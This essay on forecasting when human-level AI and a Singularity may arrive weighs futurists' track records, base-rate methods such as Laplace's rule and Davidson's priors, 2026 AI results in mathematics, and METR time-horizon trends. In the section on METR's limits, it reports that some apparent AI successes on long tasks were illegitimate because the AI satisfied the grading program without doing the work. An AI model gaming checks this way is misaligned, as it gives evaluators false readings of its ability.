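Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would read documents on their phone screens, but he also expected ground vehicles to increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thought the record of writers like Asimov was good enough to justify taking forecasts about AI seriously, since they were guessing casually and today's forecasters work much harder at it. He also thought overconfidence and ignorance are separate faults, because someone who is right about 45% of their bold predictions knows something about the future, even if they claimed to be 90% sure.

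The table is weak evidence about dates, though, because most of the predictions had no clear date and Arb usually filled in the writer's average. Only 18 of the scored predictions were difficult, about technology and clearly dated, and the writers got 11 of those right.

The software engineer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict. He went through Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and everyone whose predictions he could score did badly: the physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Patrick Dixon 10%. For contrast, he added people he remembered as good forecasters, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored 50%. Luu thinks the bad forecasters applied one big idea to every subject and never studied their mistakes, while the good ones knew their own field in detail. This is plausible, but he admits that he picked the good ones knowing they had done well.

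The scores for Kurzweil's predictions depend on who grades them. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009 in detail. By his own count, 127 of his 147 predictions for that year were correct (86%). In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the book into 172 predictions and gave them to nine volunteers, who overall rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers rated 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Luu's 7% is for a different list of predictions, from Wikipedia.

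The same book's predictions for 2019 did worse. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, assessors rated 24% true or weakly true and 67% false or weakly false. Many of the misses were about virtual reality, such as phone calls so lifelike that you could not tell whether the other person was in the room.

Luu attributes the errors to Kurzweil's habit of assuming that progress in every field is at least exponential and rounding the data up to fit. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year, so people's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking. The actual rise in the United States was about 0.2 years per year. By 2016 he expected life expectancy to reach that faster rate in 2029, about eighteen years later than he had first predicted.

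### Forecasts of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied a database of 257 AI predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the middle of the range if the forecaster gave one, or the year the forecaster gave with a 50% probability.

Armstrong and Sotala used the dates to test a common suspicion about AI forecasters, that they expect AI just in time to save them from dying. The journalist Kevin Kelly called this the Maes-Garreau law. They could estimate how long the forecaster would live for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version with 65 predictions, also gives little support to the suspicion. If it were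 right, older forecasters would expect AI sooner, but the correlation between age and predicted waiting time was −0.017, practically zero.

The evidence was stronger for another suspicion, often expressed as a joke, that forecasters always put AI twenty years away. That is soon enough to be exciting and late enough that the forecaster will have retired before anyone can check. Armstrong and Sotala found that 34 of the 95 predictions put AI's arrival 16 to 25 years after the forecast. If people give the same answer whatever the year, their answer contains little information about when AI will arrive.

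Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, and many people repeated the claim. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explained that the database did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so I. J. Good and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. When Armstrong sorted the forecasters properly, 54% of predictions by researchers working on artificial general intelligence fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. One likely reason for the difference is that people choose to work on general AI because they already expect it soon.

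Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but still thought that experts are bad at predicting when AI will arrive. They disagree with each other by decades, many of their past predictions have failed, and they lack what psychologists think people need to develop expertise, above all quick feedback. Someone forecasting the first human-level AI may work for forty years without learning whether the forecast was right, whereas a weather forecaster can find out the next day.

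Public predictions are also a biased sample of what researchers think. AI Impacts found that surveys of similar people gave dates for AI roughly a decade later, perhaps because people with exciting views are more likely to announce them. All six predictions from before 1980 gave a shorter time to AI than the median for the whole database, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between "grind" (known kinds of work) and "insight" (new ideas) helps to explain these errors. They gave the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of insight. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when it would be solved. A proof found with AI settled it in November 2026, which weakens the assumption that a missing insight has to come from a human. It doesn't make insights predictable, since nobody in 2012 could have given that date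 with any confidence.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century failed. But he had called it only "more probable than not", which could mean as little as 51%, so we can learn little about his calibration from one failure.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window that hasn't closed yet. He gave exact years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising it within the next thirty. He based the window largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is nearly the same as Vinge's window.

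In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) said he still held to this schedule. He described the event as creating, or becoming, creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". By December 2026, almost 22 of the window's 26 years have passed. AI has solved mathematical problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, but no publicly known system surpasses people in every dimension. Vinge was right that the event would not happen before 2005, and the rest of his forecast has four years left.

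Those 22 years should have lowered his confidence if he had learned nothing else in the meantime. Vinge gave no probabilities, so suppose that "surprised" meant 5% for a date before 2005 and 5% for a date after 2030 or never, with the other 90% spread evenly over the 26 years between. At the end of 2026, the possibilities still open are 2027–2030, which had 90% × 4/26 = 13.8%, and later or never, which had 5%. The probability of a Singularity by the end of 2030 is then

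13.8 / (13.8 + 5) = 73%

It was 95% in 1993. If "surprised" meant 10% on each side, the answer is 55%. Much has happened in AI since 1993, and that should count for more than the passing of time.

In 1998 Vinge thought software complexity was the thing most likely to prevent a Singularity. If engineers kept designing programs step by step, he would bet on complexity preventing one. If they turned to unpredictable methods that resembled biology, he thought a Singularity was probably coming. He guessed that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be easiest to describe in the terms we use for animals.

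This was a good guess. In 2012, fourteen years later, a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the present wave of AI. Developers train such networks on examples instead of writing their rules. They often can't predict what the networks will do, and they borrow methods from biology to study them. Most of the world's software is still conventional, but the most capable AI systems are the kind Vinge told people to watch for.

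The evidence for his other signs is less clear. He expected the best research organizations to stop being short of scientists and engineers. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, yet in 2025 these companies were reportedly offering star researchers more than $100 million each, which suggests that skilled people were still scarce. He also expected technology to cause lasting unemployment, rather than just move workers from one industry to another. Entry-level programming jobs have become harder to find, but there is no clear sign of such unemployment across whole economies.

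In 1993 Vinge also wrote that if there was to be no Singularity, hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips. The speed of individual processors did level off around 2005, but the main cause was heat, and manufacturers kept total computing power growing by running many processors side by side. Overall, the signs support Vinge's account of how a Singularity would approach. They are much less useful for judging his dates, because he never said how long after the signs the Singularity would come.

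Kurzweil's main dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity, are not due yet either. He measures human-level AI by the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. The researchers Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute chats took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass by 2029 under much harder rules, including two-hour interviews. He has changed his date for unlimited life expectancy but not his date for human-level AI, which looks far more reasonable now than when he first gave it.

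### What a poor record does to a new forecast

The failure of every past date for human-level AI doesn't show that the current dates will fail too. Simon's date of 1985 had to fail whether human-level AI arrives in 2029 or in 2100, so its failure is not evidence for one year over the other. If people keep forecasting an event, every date before it will fail, even if the event is near.

In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. By the 1980s a skeptic could have cited their missed deadline. A commenter on Armstrong's post recalls that Kurzweil then predicted a computer victory for 1998. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Alan Turing's forecast came true late. He wrote in 1950 that in about fifty years, judges would fail to identify the machine at least 30% of the time after five minutes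 of questioning. It took about 75 years.

The failures count against the method behind them. Many early forecasters expected AI to arrive when computers reached the power of the brain. Armstrong and Sotala note that this works only if no new insight is needed, a step the forecasters often left out. Their record is a reason to doubt the same argument today, but a much weaker reason to doubt forecasts based on measurements of what AI systems can do, because Simon had no such measurements.

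Many people used to put human-level AI about twenty years away, while some forecasters in 2026 expect major milestones within a year or two. But predictions of rapid progress have been wrong before. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later denied saying it.

The record is a better guide to how far we should trust a forecaster's confidence than to which date is right. Suppose that a forecaster gives 90% to a Superhuman AI Researcher by 2030. If her confidence is like Kahn and Wiener's, events that she calls 90% likely happen about 45% of the time. If she is well calibrated, they happen 90% of the time. A reader who can't tell which, and has no other evidence about AI, might give each an even chance:

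0.5 × 45% + 0.5 × 90% = 67.5%

If the reader has good reason to think the forecaster's evidence is better than the older forecasters' was, and gives her an 80% chance of being well calibrated, the probability rises to 81%. To accept her full 90%, the reader would have to be certain that she isn't overconfident in the way they were.

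## Base rates for unprecedented events

Someone who distrusts individual forecasters can start instead from a base rate, the frequency of comparable past events. A Singularity has never happened, so its frequency is zero, but that doesn't mean its probability is zero, because unprecedented events do sometimes happen.

One way round this is to estimate the hazard rate, the yearly chance of an event that has not happened yet. At a constant hazard rate h, the chance of the event within T years is

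1 − (1 − h)^T

Nobody knows the hazard rate for AI that matches human researchers, but past failures are some evidence about it. The field of AI began with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so researchers have been trying for 70 years. If the hazard rate had been 10% a year throughout, the chance of 70 years without success would have been about 0.06%. If it had been 1% a year, the chance would have been about half. So the record practically rules out a constant rate of 10%, but it is only weak evidence against 1%.

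### The rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to turn a record like this into a probability. Suppose you know only that the sun has risen on each of the past N days. Laplace assumed that the daily chance of a sunrise is constant but unknown, and that before the first day every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). You get the same result by adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the fraction of days on which the sun rose.

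For AI, N counts years of failure. The chance of failing again next year is (N + 1)/(N + 2), the chance of failing the year after that is (N + 2)/(N + 3), and so on. When we multiply T of these fractions together, nearly everything cancels and leaves (N + 1)/(N + T + 1). The chance of success within T years is the remainder:

T / (N + T + 1)

With N = 70 and T = 10, the probability is 10/81, or about 12%. For the four years from 2027 to 2030, it is 4/75, or about 5%. By this rule, a window starting now would have to last 71 years to reach a probability of 50%, and 639 years to reach 90%.

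Even 12% is probably too high, because Laplace's rule starts by assuming a 50% chance of success in the first year. Anyone who applied it in 1956 would have given human-level AI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. That is more optimistic than Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1965 that it would arrive within twenty.

Suppose the chance in the first year was 1 in 300 instead. This amounts to starting with one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures, rather than one of each. For a first-year chance of 1 in X, the formula becomes

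T / (N + T + X − 1)

and the chance of success in the next ten years falls to 10/379, or 2.6%.

| Chance in the first year | First ten years, as seen in 1956 | 2027–2036, as seen now | 2027–2030, as seen now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 91% | 12% | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 1 in 300 | 3.2% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

Every row uses the same 70 years of failure, yet the estimates for the next ten years differ by a factor of thirteen. Those failures cut the optimist's estimate from 91% to 12%, but they hardly change the estimate of someone who started at 1 in 300, because a person who expected AI to take centuries isn't surprised that it hasn't arrived after 70 years.

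### Davidson's estimate of 2021

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, is the most thorough attempt to choose a sensible starting assumption. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. If a Singularity requires AGI first, it can't be more likely than AGI within any period starting now.

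Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received a yearly update on how much work had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet. He asked what that person should believe in 2021. The answer is a prior, a probability to start from before looking at more specific evidence. He called it "semi-informative" because it draws on general knowledge about technology, whereas Laplace assumed complete ignorance.

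The calculation has four inputs: the chance of success on the first trial, the number of imaginary successes to start with (which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate), the date when serious work began, and the definition of a trial. The first matters most, and Davidson chose it by considering broad classes of technology, such as ambitious but feasible goals that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to reach. He favored a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and thought anything above 1 in 50 or below 1 in 3,000 would be hard to justify. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 gave a 4% probability of AGI by the end of 2036, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule.

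Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) used diagrams to explain the method, which treats AI research as a sequence of trials that each either produce AGI or fail. A commenter on the LessWrong version called the method useless because AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", and certainly not one with a sensible probability. Davidson had already argued that the trials are only a convenient way to generate a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will require, and that this distribution can be reasonable even if research doesn't consist of separate trials. His argument answers the objection about trials but not the one about the probability, and he himself called the choice of comparison classes highly subjective.

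### Researchers and computing power as clocks

A calendar year is an odd unit for measuring progress towards an invention, because far more people work on AI in a year now than in 1960. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions of a trial: a fixed percentage increase in the total number of years researchers have spent on AI, and a fixed percentage increase in the computing power developers use for the largest AI systems.

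Trials accumulate faster during an investment surge if they are counted by doublings of computing power instead of by years. Suppose that computing power doubles every two years for fifty years and then every six months for the next ten. The last decade adds 10 trials to the earlier 50 if each year is a trial, and 20 to the earlier 25 if each doubling is. If the first fifty years brought no success, Laplace's rule gives the last decade a 16% chance of success counting by years and 43% counting by doublings.

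Davidson's results for AGI by 2036 show the same effect:

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High | High, with serious work starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his central estimate he set the initial weights by intuition, with 30% on each clock and 10% on the possibility that AGI is impossible. This gave an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036. He also tried treating AGI as several separate achievements, which lowered the probability in the early decades but made little difference to the figure for 2036.

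A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* proposed counting the people who take an interest in when AI will arrive. If their number grows exponentially, a person picked at random from everyone who takes an interest before AI arrives probably lives near the end of that period, with a median of one more doubling in the count before AI arrives. This is close to applying Laplace's rule with people instead of years as the trials. The method gives early dates, but the number of interested people is a poor measure of progress toward AI because their interest does little to advance it.

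Davidson's figures date from March 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the 8% is not a current estimate. The person in isolation would still not know what AI systems can do today, because they learn each year only that AGI does not exist. Davidson's conclusion that decades of failure are not strong evidence against AGI arriving soon has aged better. Anyone whose prior probability of AGI by 2036 was below about 5% must have assumed from the beginning that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

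### A test on famous mathematical problems

AGI cannot be used to test whether base rates work for unprecedented events, because it is a single event that has not happened. Famous open problems in mathematics are a better test, because nobody can describe a proof before finding it and there are enough problems to estimate how often they are solved.

In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal reported how long conjectures stay open. AI Impacts had collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when each was posed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020. To account for conjectures that were still open, it used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to include patients who are still alive when a study ends. The share of conjectures still open fell exponentially, with a half-life of 117 years. An open conjecture therefore had about a 0.6%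 chance of being resolved in the next year, whether it was new or a century old.

Bergal listed several possible biases. People may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved, and especially hard problems may be more famous. There were also few data points for the longest waits. Even so, Bergal suggested that the result might help forecast open theoretical problems in AI. If AGI depended on one missing idea with the same half-life, the chance of finding it within four years would be 2.3%.

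*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The earlier record was four in a year. At Bergal's rate, about 0.3 of 100 problems would be resolved in six months, so the actual number was roughly a hundred times higher.

The gap is far too large for differences between the two lists to explain. Bergal's rate fits the earlier period reasonably well. It implies about 20 resolutions between 1992 and 2025 on a list kept at 100 problems, and djbinder's count for those 34 years was below 32. Anyone using that rate would have looked well calibrated for decades, then been badly wrong within months.

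The Riemann hypothesis shows how far wrong base rates can be. At the end of 2025 it had been open for 166 years, so Laplace's rule gave it a 1 in 168 chance, or 0.6%, of being settled in 2026. Bergal's hazard rate gave the same figure. The median date for settling it was late in the twenty-second century by Laplace's rule and 2142 by Bergal's half-life. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with the company's Claude models. Luck could explain that one success, but not 32 results in six months.

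AI companies' successes go beyond a few unusually easy targets. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), OpenAI gave about 4,000 problems to its AI agents and in October released solutions to 372 of them, or about 9%. On average, each took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models. OpenAI did not publish the list of failures, so outsiders can't yet tell which kinds of problem the method fails on.

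thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the release settled 90 of the top 500 open problems on another ranking, or 18%. That ranking, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), relies on language models' comparisons of how important the problems are. It is not an expert consensus, and the exact share depends on it. But a list based on judged importance and a list based on mentions in papers both lost a large fraction of their problems within months.

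### When the process changes

A base rate is useful because it averages over details that forecasters tend to get wrong. For most of the past century, a mathematician who felt that the Riemann hypothesis was about to be settled would have done well to remember how rarely famous problems are solved. The same caution applies to anyone who feels that AGI must be close, given the poor record of earlier forecasters. But the average is a good guide only while the process that produced it continues. Laplace recognized this limit in his own rule of succession, writing that someone who understood what makes the sun rise should be far more confident of tomorrow's sunrise than the rule allowed.

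In mathematics, people who watched the process predicted better than the base rate did. Before the 2026 wave of AI advances, the mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science (*AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*) that within a few years AI would work through the literature and solve thousands of conjectures, a few of them high-profile. There were also public signs, such as AI systems winning gold in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that on August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced ten further advances by an unreleased model, including solutions to three problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

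Even close observers expected the proof too late, though. In thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky notes that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. That was more than a century earlier than the base rate suggested, but still nine years too late.

The mathematical results also show why many low probability estimates can be wrong at the same time. Bergal's rate comes from problems that different people solved in different centuries, whereas in 2026 a few AI systems worked on all of them at once. The 32 resolutions therefore resulted mostly from one change and were not independent. A single improvement in AI research could likewise shorten the wait for several missing inventions.

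Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should work for anything that developers can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. If he is right, the 70 years since 1956 are a poor guide to the next four. But a computer can check a proof with little computation, while testing an idea in AI research may take an expensive training run, so the success in mathematics does not show that he is right.

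Davidson's method can allow for a change in AI research by moving the date when serious work began. Suppose a forecaster thinks a new phase began at the start of 2025, leaving two years of failure to count. Laplace's rule then gives a 4/7, or 57%, probability of success in 2027–2030. Starting instead from a first-year probability of 1 in 300 gives 1.3%. With only two years of data, the result depends almost entirely on the starting assumption, so a forecaster who drops a misleading base rate this way needs other kinds of evidence to replace it.

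She may also be unsure whether the process has changed. Say she gives AGI a 5% chance by the end of 2030 if it has not and an 80% chance if it has, and thinks a change is 30% likely:

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 80% = 27.5%

That is more than five times the base rate, even though she still thinks the old process has probably continued. To reach an overall probability of 90%, she would need much stronger evidence of a change. Even if she gave AGI a 95% chance under the new process, she would have to be about 94% sure that the change had happened.

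## Extrapolating technology trends

If a measurable quantity has improved at a steady rate for years, a forecaster can extend the trend to estimate when the quantity will reach a chosen level. This method takes account of progress towards an event, whereas a base rate reflects only whether the event has happened. Some of the best-known current forecasts of when AI research will be automated, including the AI Futures Project's, began with a trend of this kind.

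### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a cofounder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling roughly every year. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

p = p₀e^(−rt)

Here p₀ is the cost at the start, r is the rate of decline and t is the number of years since the start.

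Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, had found a different pattern in airplane factories in 1936. Costs there fell with experience:

p = ax^(−w)

Here x is the total number of units all makers have produced so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and w measures how fast the makers learn. Every doubling of x cuts the cost per unit by the same percentage.

Moore's law relates progress to time, whereas Wright's law relates it to effort, measured by production. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979, they predict the same costs whenever production grows exponentially, which it usually does. The price of solar panels, for example, has fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. If production doubles every three years, that is the same as a fall of about 26% with each doubling.

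The difference matters if growth in effort changes. Suppose investment in AI, which has risen steeply for years, levels off in 2028. Moore's law implies that progress will continue at the old rate, while Wright's law implies that it will slow. Anyone who extrapolates an AI trend from dates alone is therefore also assuming that spending will keep growing.

### How far off the forecasts are

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six such laws on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. They used hindcasting, which meant fitting each law to the data available at a past date, then comparing its forecasts of later costs with the actual costs. Wright's law was the most accurate, and Moore's was nearly as accurate. A law that combined the two fitted past data well but predicted so badly that they dropped it. Errors grew predictably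 with the length of the forecast, so forecasters can state a margin of error in advance.

Forecasts from technology trends can have very wide margins of error. Using data ending in 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that electricity from home solar systems would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with an expected range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The choice of forecasting law made little difference to the errors, about a tenth as much as the choice of technology.

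A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when a forecast based on Moore's law is wrong, one based on Wright's law is usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. Agreement between the two forecasts is therefore little more informative than either forecast alone.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a trend forecast is likely to be. They began with 66 technologies, kept the 53 that showed statistically significant improvement, and made 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each from only the five latest yearly changes in cost. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Every year it moves by a steady amount (the drift) plus a random shock, and later years do not cancel the shock. The variance of the forecast error is then

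K²(τ + τ²/m)

K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, τ is the number of years forecast, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term, τ, comes from future shocks. The second, τ²/m, comes from error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows with each year of the forecast. The second term is larger when the forecast covers more years than the data (τ > m).

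Take K = 0.15, which is their figure for solar panels, with ten years of data and a ten-year forecast:

0.15² × (10 + 10²/10) = 0.0225 × 20 = 0.45

The standard deviation is the square root, 0.67. Because this is on a logarithmic scale, it corresponds to a factor of e^0.67, or about two, in either direction. If the trend is a decline of 10% a year, the forecast is for the price to fall to 37% of its present level, and the range within one standard deviation is 19% to 72%. There is about a 7% chance that the price will be higher than today.

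The uncertainty looks worse when expressed as a date. A price falling 10% a year takes about seven years to halve, so a forecaster who expects solar panels to reach some target price in ten years could easily be off by seven years.

Actual errors were larger still because a year of unusually fast progress tended to precede another one, which roughly doubled the mean squared error. In the example, this widens the factor from 2.0 to about 2.4. Long-range progress was also slightly slower than the trends predicted, although the difference could have been chance for forecasts of up to 11 years. The corrected formula described the errors well overall, so trends in existing technologies do support reliable probability forecasts, but with wide ranges.

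### Costs and arrivals

Both studies needed years of price data, so they cover only technologies that people were already making. Wright's original study was even narrower, since it covered better ways of manufacturing a fixed design and left out new designs, according to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016). Solar panel prices since the 1950s are good evidence about prices in 2030, but before anyone had made a solar cell, there were no prices to use in predicting when the first one would appear.

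The choice of technologies also makes the method look better than it is. Farmer and Lafond used the whole record to decide which technologies were improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. Commercial nuclear power and practical solar cells both date from the late 1950s. Since then, solar panels have become about 2,330 times cheaper, while nuclear electricity has become two or three times more expensive. Farmer and Lafond left out nuclear electricity, along with 12 other technologies.

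Forecasters can use a trend to predict when a new event will happen if it happens when a known quantity reaches a known level. Farmer and Lafond gave an example in which solar power competes with a technology that costs a third as much and never gets cheaper. If the cost of solar falls by 10% a year, it catches up after ln(3)/0.10, or about 11 years. Vinge's window had the same form, with computing power as the quantity and the brain's raw power as the level, but nobody knew whether that level would be enough. To predict the automation of AI research this way, a forecaster needs a quantity that tracks research ability more closely than computing power does, and the level of that quantity at which the research is automated.

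### METR's time horizon

The leading candidate for the quantity to extrapolate is the time horizon, which the Berkeley nonprofit METR introduced in March 2025. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. It doesn't measure how long an AI can work by itself, and AIs usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do.

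METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade them. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. It then runs an AI six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on short tasks towards zero on long ones:

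P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply the curve falls.

The curve falls slowly as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%. These two numbers imply that b is about 0.58, which gives the model a 28% chance on a task that takes a human 24 hours. They also imply a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but that estimate is too unreliable to use. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

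The trend depends on where it starts and which tasks METR uses. METR (2026) replaced its original 170 tasks with a set of 228 and re-estimated how long the 50% horizon takes to double:

| Models released since | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the oldest models on the new tasks, so the two figures in the first row share some data. In the other rows, the doubling time is about a fifth shorter on the new tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, but it also changed its testing software and did not compare exactly the same models. For the trend since 2023, the 95% confidence interval on the new tasks is 107 to 161 days.

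In November 2026, METR published another update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that the models were weaker at work requiring judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

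### What the horizon misses

METR's tasks are becoming too easy to measure the most capable models reliably. In January 2026, METR had human timings for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had to estimate the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as "nearly saturated". Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, usually because the AI had satisfied the grading program without doing the work.

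The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. An AI's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

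The recent rapid growth didn't come from an easy stretch of the scale, because growth was faster on the harder part. By Lee's figures, AI went from 4 minutes in March 2023 to 40 minutes in December 2024, doubling about every six months. It then reached 12 hours by February 2026, doubling every three and a half months. Even if the last figure was really 5 hours, the bottom of its confidence interval, each doubling took less than five months.

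A more serious problem is that the tasks are tidier than real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites differences that METR itself lists: the tasks involve no other people or AIs, few of them penalize mistakes, and a program must be able to grade the answer. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR accepts that its times are probably too long, because the people it timed lacked the background that someone doing the job would have. It has also found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

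Figures from inside AI companies are lower too. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam puts the 80% horizon for real tasks at OpenAI and Google at minutes, not hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

### From the trend to a date

If the horizon is h today and doubles every d months, it will reach a longer horizon H after

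d × log₂(H/h) months

Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours in early 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 500 times as long, which is about nine doublings away. At four months per doubling, AI would reach a one-year horizon in three years, in early 2029. At seven months per doubling, METR's rounded figure for the whole period since 2019, AI would reach it in just over five years, in 2031.

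Both rates are defensible. The faster one fits the recent data better, but it is based on fewer years and could reflect a temporary boost. For example, companies have moved much more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards success, but they can't keep raising its share forever.

The date also depends on how long a horizon automated research needs. These are the waiting times from early 2026, at the 80% success rate:

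| Horizon needed | Doublings | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 5.4 | 1.8 years | 3.1 years |
| 1 working year | 9.0 | 3.0 years | 5.2 years |
| 3 working years | 10.6 | 3.5 years | 6.2 years |
| 10 working years | 12.3 | 4.1 years | 7.2 years |
| 100 working years | 15.6 | 5.2 years | 9.1 years |

Five of these ten dates fall before the end of 2030. A reader who weighted all ten equally, which is as arbitrary as any other weighting, would put the chance of automated research by then at 50%. To reach 90%, she would have to be nearly sure of the four-month rate and nearly sure that ten years is enough.

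The table assumes that every doubling takes the same time. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, AI reaches a one-year horizon in two years and an infinite horizon after 40 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, AI takes four and a half years to reach a one-year horizon. METR found in 2025 that a steady exponential fitted the data much better than a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time, and it has seen no sign of a slowdown. But small changes in the doubling time are hard to detect in noisy data.

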